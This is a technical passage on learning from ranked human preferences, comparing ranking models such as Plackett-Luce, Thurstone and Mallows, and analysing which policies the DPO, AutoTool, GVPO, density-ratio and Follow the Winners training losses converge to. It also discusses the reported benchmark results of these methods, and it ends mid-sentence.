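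Practitioners often use the product anyway. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by asking people to rank several responses and splitting each ranking into all its pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots, describes rank-breaking as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure. With enough data, rank-breaking still recovers the true scores. By the race argument, each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the expected loss for each pair is lowest at the true score difference, and the true scores therefore minimise the loss for every pair at once. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) also relies on rank-breaking to keep pairwise preferences consistent.

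This guarantee holds when each ranking is split into all its pairs, or into pairs selected without looking at the ranking, but not when pairs are selected by their places in it. In the example with strengths 1, 2 and 4, C comes first and A last with probability 8/21, while A comes first and C last with probability 1/21. Keeping only the best and worst item of each ranking would therefore give odds of 8 for C over A, when the true odds are 4. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest.

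*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to estimate a reward from $n$ rankings of $K$ responses, assuming that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full rankings, and the other splits them into pairs. Both estimates have an error that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance in large samples.

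The difference is small in simple cases. Suppose raters repeatedly rank the same items, all with equal scores. The standard large-sample formulas give the following variances, multiplied by the number of rankings, for an estimated score difference.

| Data used from each ranking | Three items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|
| One pair selected at random | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| The winner only | 6.00 | 16.00 |
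| All pairs, as if independent observations | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| The full ranking, with its joint likelihood | 3.43 | 2.65 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs raises the variance by 4% for three items and 13% for eight. Discarding most of the ranking raises it far more. The pairs in the third row are not independent, because they come from the same ranking. For eight items, treating them as 28 independent observations would give a variance of 1.00, a third of the true value.

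Zhu and colleagues prove a finite-sample error bound for the full-ranking method that grows in proportion to $K^2$, while their bound for split pairs has no such factor. They attribute the $K^2$ factor to a loose analysis, since longer rankings should not make estimates worse.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that longer rankings help. In each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm receives a prompt, selects up to $K$ responses whose rewards are still uncertain, and observes a Plackett-Luce ranking of them. At the end it picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. If every set has $K$ responses, the average reward lost compared with picking the best responses is at most of order $d/\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible as $T$ grows. They also proved that no algorithm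 can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case. Both bounds shrink as $K$ grows, but they differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so exactly how much a longer ranking helps remains open.

Lee and colleagues' bound for split pairs has the same leading term as their bound for full rankings, and splitting did slightly better in simulations. With 100 possible responses and sets of five, the loss after 200 rounds was 0.02 with split pairs and 0.04 with full rankings. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compare estimates from the same data, because each method in the simulations also selected which responses to compare. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximations that the full-ranking version needs for that selection.

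### Other ranking models

The conversions between pairwise, top-1 and full-ranking probabilities depend on the Plackett-Luce model. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) explains that this model is one of a family, called random utility models, that dates back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. In these models, each item has a fixed score plus noise, and the highest total wins. Gumbel noise gives Plackett-Luce, while Thurstone's model uses normal noise.

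Suppose A beats B with probability 2/3, A beats C with probability 2/3, and B and C are evenly matched. A wins a three-way contest 50% of the time under Plackett-Luce and 51.6% of the time under Thurstone's model with independent noise of equal variance. Under Thurstone's model, the ratio of A's win probability to B's rises from 2 to 2.13 when C joins, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails. The pairwise probabilities still determine all the others, but through a different formula. Using the wrong formula can cause large errors when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, someone who treated Thurstone data as Plackett-Luce data would estimate a ratio between two policy probabilities almost twice as high from the three-way winners as from the pairs.

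A Mallows model has a central order $\sigma_0$ and a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1 instead of scores. The probability of an order $\sigma$ is proportional to $\phi^{d(\sigma, \sigma_0)}$, where the distance $d$ is, in the most common version, the number of pairs the two orders rank differently. With central order C, B, A and $\phi = 1/2$, the top-1 probabilities of C, B and A are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as under Plackett-Luce with strengths 4, 2 and 1. But C ranks above A with probability 76% under Mallows and 80% under Plackett-Luce. So top-1 probabilities determine pairwise probabilities only if the type of model is known.

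A Mallows model also reveals less about a policy. If its central order is the order of the log-ratio scores and $\phi$ is fixed, all policies whose scores have the same order give the same ranking probabilities. In the four-trajectory example, the target and the policy halfway to it both have the order D, C, B, A, so no amount of Mallows ranking data could distinguish them.

Tang and Feng turned a Mallows model with a different distance into a training loss. For a pair in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$, the loss is

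$$-\log \phi(x) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)}}.$$

The fraction is a smooth substitute for a penalty of 1 when the model orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. Suppose raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, and the policy's scores give that preference a Bradley-Terry probability of $q$. For fixed $\phi$, the expected loss is proportional to $p + (1 - 2p)q$, which keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1 whenever $p$ is above one half. A preference of 51% and one of 99% therefore both push the scores apart without limit, and the loss does not recover $p$. Tang and Feng report strong results for this method on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but these benchmarks test the quality of a model's answers, and a method can do well on them without recovering any particular policy.

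### Several groups of raters

Even if every rater follows a Plackett-Luce model, the pooled data may not. Suppose raters belong to $k$ groups, each with its own scores, and nobody records which group each rater belongs to. The observed probabilities are then averages over the groups. Each group has its own target policy, so recovering the policies requires separating the groups first.

The groups can be impossible to detect from pairwise data. In the next table, each population has two groups of equal size, and the three numbers are the strengths of A, B and C.

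| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Second group | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 1 |
| Probability of A above B, A above C, B above C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Top-1 probabilities of A, B, C | 5/14, 4/14, 5/14 | 4/14, 5/14, 5/14 |
| Probability of each order with B in the middle | 3/14 | 1/7 |
| Probability of each order with A in the middle | 1/7 | 3/14 |

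In both populations, the second group's scores are the first group's with the sign reversed. If one group prefers one option to another with probability $p$, the other group does so with probability $1 - p$, so each option in a pair wins half the time overall. Raters who are all indifferent would produce the same pairwise data. Three-way rankings distinguish the populations. In the first, the groups disagree most about A and C, so each puts B in the middle more often than anywhere else.

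Longer rankings help separate groups of raters because all the preferences in one ranking come from the same rater, while two separate comparisons may come from members of different groups. But rankings of a given length can separate only a limited number of groups. Identifiability is full if it holds for all possible scores and group sizes, and generic if the exceptions have zero volume among those possibilities. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia) established the first three results in the table below, and *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) established the last two.

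| Data | Groups | Items | Are the groups identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | $k$ | $2k-1$ or fewer | Not in every case |
| Full rankings | 2 | 4 or more | Always |
| Full rankings | Up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ | $m$, at least 6 | Generically |
| Winners of three-way contests | 2 | 4 or more | Generically |
| Pairs | 2 | 5 or more | Generically |

With eight items, for example, the formula in the third row gives $3! = 6$ groups. Zhao and colleagues cite a published analysis that divided Irish voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. By the first row, rankings of seven or fewer items may not determine four groups uniquely, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

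For the last row, Zhang and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons are almost always enough to identify two hidden groups of raters when there are at least five items. This corrects a common claim, made by Raheja and Pochhi, that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. Counting unknowns makes the five-item threshold plausible. Two groups with $m$ items have $2(m-1)$ free score differences and one unknown group size, so five items give nine unknowns and ten pairwise probabilities, while four items give seven unknowns and only six probabilities. The groups with reversed scores are among the exceptions, however many items there are. Real groups close to such an exception would be identifiable in principle, but separating them would take a great deal of data.

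Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied these results to language models in *MoPLEx*. They trained a small model on synthetic rankings with two to four hidden groups and tested whether it could sort the rankings by group. Given only pairs from three or four groups, it did no better than guessing. With longer rankings, it recovered the groups.

Real data sets often have short rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen them by adding responses generated by the base model below all the original ones, in no particular order. They prove that $k$ groups are identifiable if the original ranking has at least two responses, there are at least $k$ extra ones, and the extra ones all have different scores within each group. The proof assumes known probabilities for partial rankings in which any response, including an extra one, can come first. The training data never contain rankings with an extra response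 first, because the method puts the extra responses at the bottom without asking a rater. The proof therefore doesn't show that the groups are identifiable from the data the method uses. Li and colleagues checked the placement by scoring the extra responses with trained ranking models, and over 81% scored below the originals.

The method still worked well in tests. On UltraFeedback, a data set with four responses per prompt, Li and colleagues treated four grading criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, as the hidden groups. Their method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27%, close to chance, for three methods based on mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. It also predicted 75.0% of pairwise preferences correctly. That figure fell to 71.6% when they split the rankings into pairs, to 70.7% without the extra responses, and to 65.5% with a single group. Modelling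 the groups therefore improved accuracy more than using longer rankings did. The version without extra responses had only four items for four groups, well below the threshold, but still beat the Bradley-Terry mixtures by about ten points. One likely reason is that every item has its own free score in the theorems, whereas a language model must score the responses to thousands of prompts with the same weights.

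## Training losses and the policies that minimise them

The goal of training is to find a policy with the lowest average loss on the data. Suppose that data are unlimited, that any two trajectories can be sampled and compared, and that the network can represent any policy. Then DPO, its ranking version, AutoTool's cross-entropy and a squared-error loss called GVPO all have the target policy $\pi^*$ as their only minimiser, although they need different data and update the policy differently. The losses used in relative density-ratio optimisation and in the winner-based training of *Follow the Winners* are minimised by policies other than $\pi^*$.

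### DPO on pairs and on rankings

DPO needs a prompt, two trajectories and a label for the one that a rater preferred. If $\tau_w$ won and $\tau_l$ lost, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_\theta(\tau_w) - s_\theta(\tau_l))}},$$

where $s_\theta$ is the log-ratio score of the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that these scores give to the observed result.

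For a pair of trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$, let $p$ be the probability that raters prefer $\tau$, and $q$ the probability under the policy's scores. The average loss on the pair, $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, is minimised only at $q = p$. If the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model with the rewards as scores, then at the minimum every difference between the policy's scores must equal the difference in rewards. The scores therefore equal the rewards up to a constant, and since probabilities sum to one, $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser.

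The lowest possible average loss is above zero. In the four-trajectory example, raters prefer D to B two times in three, so the target policy has an average loss of 0.64 on this pair, compared with 0.69 for the reference policy. A training loss well below 0.64 would mean the policy had fitted the individual labels and overshot the target policy.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, point out that many training losses have gradients of the same form,

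$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x),$$

so that a training step pushes the log-probability of trajectory $i$ up if $w_i$ is positive and down if it is negative. For DPO, the winner's coefficient is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy's scores gave to the wrong result, and the loser's is the same number with a minus sign. Averaged over raters, the coefficient of $\tau$ is $\beta(p - q)$. The push stops when the two probabilities agree.

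Rafailov and colleagues also give a version for rankings of $N$ trajectories, which replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with the Plackett-Luce probability of the observed order $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(\tau^{\sigma(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} e^{s_\theta(\tau^{\sigma(j)})}}.$$

The average loss is the entropy of the raters' rankings, which does not depend on the policy, plus the KL divergence from the raters' ranking distribution to the policy's. The average loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal on every set, and by Zou and colleagues' theorem, only $\pi^*$ achieves this.

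The coefficients again sum to zero, because each stage adds $\beta$ to the chosen trajectory's coefficient and subtracts a total of $\beta$ from the coefficients of all the trajectories still available, including the chosen one, in proportion to their strengths. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, where all scores are zero, and the data contain the order D, C, B, A. With $\beta = 1$, the coefficients are 0.75 for D, 0.42 for C, −0.08 for B and −1.08 for A. A's coefficient is the largest in magnitude because A lost at every stage.

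### AutoTool's cross-entropy

Zou and colleagues train on neither of these losses. They argue that fitting the distribution over all $N!$ orders is infeasible and that their theorem justifies a simpler loss on the policy itself. For each prompt it takes a set $\mathcal{T}$ of sampled trajectories, their rewards, and their probabilities under the reference policy. Their Equation 8 is, for one prompt,

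$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} q^*(\tau) \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{T}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau')\, e^{R(\tau')/\beta}}, \qquad p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{T}} \pi_\theta(\tau')}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of $q^*$ by $Z(x)$ turns each term into a probability under $\pi^*$. So $q^*(\tau)$ is the probability that the target policy produces $\tau$, given that it produces some member of the set, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the same probability for the policy in training. The loss compares the two policies after renormalising both within the sampled set, so computing it does not require the incomputable $Z(x)$.

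For a given set, the loss is lowest when $p_\theta = q^*$, which means that the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ have the same ratios as those under $\pi^*$. If this holds for every set, the summing step shows, without the theorem about rankings, that $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser.

Equation 8 uses a different ranking model from the theorem. The share $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a top-1 probability in a Plackett-Luce model whose scores are the policy's log-probabilities, $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, whereas the theorem's scores are $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$. The two models can favour different trajectories. Between B and D in the four-trajectory example, Equation 8's target share for B is 60%, but D ranks first with probability 2/3 under the theorem's model. Both models still lead to the same policy because Equation 8 includes the reference policy in the target shares $q^*$ instead of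 in the scores.

A loss that follows the theorem directly would be no harder to compute. Since the top-1 probabilities determine all the others, it is enough to match those:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-1}} = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}} \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{s_\theta(\tau')}}.$$

This has $N$ terms, not $N!$, and the same unique minimiser. The number of orders is therefore not a reason to prefer Equation 8.

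To find the gradient of Equation 8, write out $\log p_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} q^*(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau) + \log \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The second term has no factor $q^*$ because the target shares sum to one. Its gradient is $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, since the derivative of $\pi_\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$ times the derivative of its logarithm. Hence

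$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \big[q^*(\tau) - p_\theta(\tau)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

Each coefficient is the target share minus the current share. The target shares and the current shares each sum to one within the set, so the coefficients sum to zero. The loss depends only on the ratios between the sampled trajectories' probabilities, so multiplying them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged. When the set contains all four trajectories, the coefficients at the start of training are −0.2 for A, 0 for B, and 0.1 for both C and D.

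The two ranking models behave differently when trajectories have different lengths. Suppose a set contains one trajectory of 200 tokens and another of 300, and every token has probability 0.9 under the reference. The shorter trajectory is then about 38,000 times as probable. If the longer one has a reward higher by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, its target share in Equation 8 is still only 0.4%, so its coefficient is tiny. Under the top-1 loss with log-ratio scores, its target share is 62% and its starting share is 50%. With full-length trajectories, training on Equation 8 can therefore concentrate on whichever member of the set is shortest or most predictable, and the policy can learn slowly about the rest. Zou and colleagues reduce this effect by masking everything except the tool-selection steps, but their loss then no longer uses whole-trajectory probabilities.

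### AutoTool on benchmarks

Zou and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 200,000 example trajectories that use 460 tools. To choose a tool, the model writes a reason and then produces a vector. The system then samples a tool, giving higher probability to tools whose own vectors are closer to this one. This lets the model select tools that it was not trained on. In the first phase, they trained the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the examples, and then with reinforcement learning. In the second phase, they applied the ranking framework for three epochs, with eight rollouts per question.

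They compared the result with SFT alone and with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and the related ARPO. GRPO weights each sampled answer by how far its reward is from its group's average. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: SFT | GRPO | ARPO | AutoTool | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SFT | GRPO | ARPO | AutoTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
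| AIME25 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.6 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 30.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 34.3 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| 2Wiki (search) | 37.9 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 22.0 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| Bamboogle (search) | 40.2 | 52.8 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| V-Chart (images) | 16.3 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
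| V-Math (images) | 44.6 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 28.4 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| V-Code (images) | 48.6 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| MMSearch (images, search) | – | – | – | – | 39.7 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |

AutoTool beats SFT and GRPO in every comparison, by an average of about 11 and 4 points respectively on Qwen3-8B. Its average lead over ARPO is smaller, at 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.7 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of the 19 comparisons with ARPO, it wins 15, ties three and loses one, which is AIME25 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so that loss is a difference of one problem, as is the win on AIME25 with Qwen3-8B.

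Some of the reported figures do not agree. The text gives AutoTool's average gain over GRPO and ARPO on AIME24 as 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but the gains in the table are 10 and 0, which average 5. A second table lists 68.8 for the same model on AIME24. No single run on 30 problems could produce that score, so it may be an average over several runs.

The second phase made the model pick the right tool substantially more often. When Zou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct tool before each call, it scored 35.2 on HotpotQA, against 33.2 when it chose for itself, and it scored the same on AIME24 either way. Qwen3-8B still scored 66.7 on AIME24 and 43.8 on HotpotQA when restricted to 886 tools absent from training.

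These results are evidence that the full recipe produces capable tool users. They are weaker evidence for Equation 8, because no run replaced it with another loss, such as DPO, in the second phase. Zou and colleagues also did not measure the distance between the trained policy and $\pi^*$, and a policy can score well on tasks while being far from $\pi^*$. One way to check is to compute the reward minus the log-ratio score for sampled trajectories of the same prompt. At $\pi^*$ this difference is the same for every trajectory, so its spread shows how far training has fallen short.

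### Matching centred rewards: GVPO

GVPO, short for group variance policy optimisation, trains on exactly this spread. It needs $k$ trajectories for a prompt and a numerical reward for each, but no rater and no model of rankings. Zhang and colleagues subtract the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratio scores and penalise the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\big(s_\theta(\tau_i) - \bar{s}_\theta\big) - \big(R(\tau_i) - \bar{R}\big)\Big]^2.$$

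The loss is zero when the scores equal the rewards up to a constant. If this holds for every group, the summing step again leaves $\pi^*$ as the only minimiser. The minimum is zero, unlike that of the DPO loss, so the loss value shows whether training has reached it.

Centring is essential because the loss would otherwise require log-ratio scores equal to the rewards themselves, which in general no policy has. Centring also makes the coefficients, $\beta[(R_i - \bar{R}) - (s_i - \bar{s})]$, sum to zero within the group. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the key to the method because it removes $Z(x)$ from the gradient. The coefficients of DPO and Equation 8 also sum to zero.

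Losses with the same minimiser can have gradients that point in different directions during training. The next table gives the coefficients in the four-trajectory example at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, with $\beta = 1$ and all four trajectories in the set.

| Trajectory | Top-1 loss with log-ratio scores | Equation 8 | GVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
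| B | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Equation 8 weights trajectories by their probability under the reference. C is twice as probable as D under the reference, so the equation pushes both equally even though D has the higher reward. At the target, every entry in the table would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimiser is the same for any sampling distribution that covers everything the reference policy can produce. Old samples can therefore be used without importance weights. These are probability ratios that other methods use to correct for an outdated sampling policy, and they can become very large. DPO and Equation 8 also have this property under the present assumptions, because their minimisers match the target on each set separately, regardless of how often that set is sampled.

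The 2025 paper also claims that the unique solution rules out bad local minima and guarantees convergence. This does not follow, because neural network training can get stuck even when the loss has only one best policy. The expanded version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), drops the claim and says only that no other minimum is as good.

Both papers also argue, citing earlier work, that the DPO loss has several minimisers because of a flaw in the Bradley-Terry model. With full comparisons and raters who follow that model, the loss has only one minimiser. It can have several when the data leave some trajectories uncompared, but so can the GVPO loss when its samples omit some trajectories.

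An experiment with parts of the GVPO loss removed shows how much the minimiser matters. For $\beta = 1$, and up to a constant factor and terms that do not depend on the policy, the loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log \pi_\theta) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_\theta, \log \pi_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_\theta, R),$$

where the variance and covariances are over sampled trajectories. Without the covariance with the reference, the minimiser is proportional to $e^{R}$, the "BT-optimal" policy that ignores the reference. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so for a real language model this policy would almost always write gibberish. Without the variance, the loss is linear in the log-probabilities and can fall forever as some trajectory's probability approaches zero, so there is no minimiser. Zhang and colleagues removed each term in turn, and both times the model produced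 incoherent text and scored zero on all five mathematics benchmarks. With both terms removed, which also leaves a loss without a minimum, training went well at first and diverged after about a tenth of the run.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with five trajectories per prompt and $\beta = 0.1$, the complete loss averaged 52.0% over the five benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for GRPO and 49.3% for the best of eight alternatives in the 2026 comparison. Over ten random seeds on a smaller model, its lead over GRPO was between 0.6 and 2.0 points. GVPO was also compared directly with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using samples from the reference policy scored by a reward model. Human judges preferred the GVPO summaries 66% of the time. GVPO uses the values of the scores and DPO uses only their order, so some of this advantage may come from richer data.

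### When the reference policy moves

In practice, GVPO resets the reference to the latest policy at every step, which changes what the whole run aims at. Zhang and colleagues work out the effect. If each round reaches its own minimiser, each multiplies the policy by another factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, so after $n$ rounds

$$\pi_n(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{nR(x,\tau)/\beta}.$$

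This is the target policy for the original reference $\pi_0$ with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$. In the four-trajectory example, one round with $\beta = 1$ gives D a probability of 20%, and ten rounds give it 90%. Every round has a unique minimiser, but the final policy depends on the number of rounds. The same would happen with Equation 8 if training refreshed $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which Zou and colleagues describe as the previous checkpoint before updating.

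The 2026 paper also adapts the loss to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher policy $\pi_t$. Setting the reward to $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{old}})$ with $\beta = 1$ makes the reference cancel, and the loss becomes the spread of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ within a group. A further version multiplies this log-ratio by a positive weight $f(\tau)$ before measuring the spread. The teacher is still the only minimiser, but the proof needs a new last step. Zero spread means that $f \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ equals some constant $C$, so

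$$\pi_\theta(\tau) = \pi_t(\tau)\, e^{C/f(\tau)}.$$

The sum of the right-hand side rises steadily with $C$ and equals one at $C = 0$, so no other value is possible.

The weights are useful because ordinary training tends to make the student's answers shorter and shorter. Zhang and colleagues divided the log-ratio by a power of the answer's length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.0% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 24.8% with a standard policy gradient. This teacher and student split text into different tokens, but the loss still works because it uses only the probabilities of whole answers.

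### Approved and rejected answers: density ratios

Relative density-ratio optimisation needs neither pairs nor rewards. Its data are single trajectories, each labelled as preferred or not. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, write $p^+$ for the distribution of preferred trajectories and $p^-$ for that of the others, and assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

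$$\pi_{\text{old}} = \alpha\, p^+ + (1-\alpha)\, p^-, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

This holds if the trajectories come from the reference policy and raters approve a fraction $\alpha$ of them for every prompt. With $t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{t}) - t\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log(1+e^{t})\big].$$

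By the mixture assumption, each trajectory contributes $(p^+ + \pi_{\text{old}})\log(1+e^t) - p^+ t$ to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $e^t = p^+/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so $\pi_\theta = p^+$. This minimiser is unique. Because the loss fixes the log-ratio $t$ of each trajectory separately, finding the minimiser requires neither a Bradley-Terry model nor the summing step.

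This minimiser is generally not $\pi^*$. By Bayes' rule, $p^+$ is the reference policy times the probability of approval, divided by $\alpha$. Therefore $p^+$ equals $\pi^*$ only if the reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the approval probability, up to a constant. Suppose that in the four-trajectory example raters approve a trajectory with probability $1/(1+e^{-R})$, which is 1/2 for A, 2/3 for B, 3/4 for C and 4/5 for D. The minimiser then has probabilities of 0.32, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.13, whereas $\pi^*$ has 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

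Sampling from the reference and keeping only approved answers gives the policy $p^+$. It can raise the probability of a trajectory by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, which is two if raters approve half of the answers. This bound keeps training stable, whereas the ratio of $p^-$ to $p^+$ used in an earlier method, direct density-ratio optimisation, can grow without limit. But the bound also limits how far the policy can improve, while the target policy for a small $\beta$ can move almost all its probability to a few excellent trajectories.

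Takahashi and colleagues measured how often an automatic judge preferred their method's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and only one labelled answer per prompt, the method won 17.3% of the time, against 15.7% for the earlier density-ratio method. On a data set that also came in paired form, dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption gave no consistent practical advantage over DPO. The method did slightly better with the Llama model, winning 17.1% of the time against DPO's 16.0%, but clearly worse with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 8.8% against 12.4%.

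### Imitating the winners

*Follow the Winners* uses rewards only to sort trajectories. Its algorithm keeps a buffer of past trajectories, repeatedly draws $C$ of them at random, and retains the $K$ with the highest returns, or total rewards. Training then raises the log-probability of these winners, with a KL penalty to hold the policy near a reference. Leaving the penalty aside, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTW}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{winners}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

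This loss is the cross-entropy between the winners' distribution and the policy, so for a fixed buffer its only minimiser is the winners' distribution. That policy depends on the buffer's contents and on the order of the returns, but not on their size.

Suppose that a large buffer holds the four trajectories in the proportions of the reference policy, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the algorithm draws two and keeps the better one. A wins only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.16. B wins with probability 0.33, C with 0.32 and D with 0.19. Making D's reward a thousand times higher would not change these probabilities, but $\pi^*$ would then put almost all its probability on D. If each round refilled the buffer from the newly fitted policy, D's share would exceed one half after three rounds and reach 97% after five. Repeated selection therefore concentrates the policy on the highest-ranked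 trajectory, unless the KL penalty, a slower buffer or an early stop limits it.

The reliance on order also matters when returns are noisy. *Follow the Winners* tested an option with a mean return of 10 against one with a mean of 0 and much noisier returns. As the noise grew, both the paper's algorithm and DPO, trained on comparisons of sampled returns, ended up choosing at random, because the worse option won about half of the comparisons. Squared-error matching, as in GVPO, does not have this bias, since the best fit to noisy rewards is their mean.

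With language models, the method performed about as well as GRPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when it kept one or two winners out of five. Keeping three made training collapse after the success rate peaked at about 40%. Each Sokoban attempt either succeeds or fails, so when fewer than three of the five succeed, failures fill the remaining winning places. The policy then learns to imitate those failures, which makes the next samples worse. On questions that required web-style search, the method reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO.

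## Trajectories that are never sampled or compared

DPO, AutoTool's cross-entropy and GVPO each have the target policy as their only minimiser when training can sample and compare any two trajectories. Real data sets contain only a handful of the vast number of possible trajectories for each prompt. All three losses depend only on ratios between the probabilities of trajectories that appear together, so they do not determine the rest of the policy.

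### What incomplete comparisons leave open

In the four-trajectory example, the target gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose raters rank A, B and C as often as anyone likes but never see D. Their rankings fix the ratios between the first three probabilities and nothing else, so every policy of the form

$$(0.2c,\; 0.3c,\; 0.3c,\; 1 - 0.8c), \qquad 0 < c \le 1.25,$$

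matches them perfectly. The target is the case $c = 1$. With $c = 1.25$ the policy never produces D, and with $c = 0.1$ it produces D 92% of the time.

With $\beta = 1$, the policy with $c = 0.1$ scores −0.53 on the training objective $J$ (expected reward minus the KL penalty), well below both the target at 0.69 and the untrained reference policy at 0.57. D has the highest reward of the four trajectories, but this can't be inferred from the rankings. If D's reward were −10, raters would still rank A, B and C the same way and the same policies would fit the rankings, although the target would then give D a probability of about three in a million.

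Data can also include every trajectory and still leave the policy open. Suppose raters compare A with B, and C with D, but never a member of one pair with a member of the other. The policies that fit are

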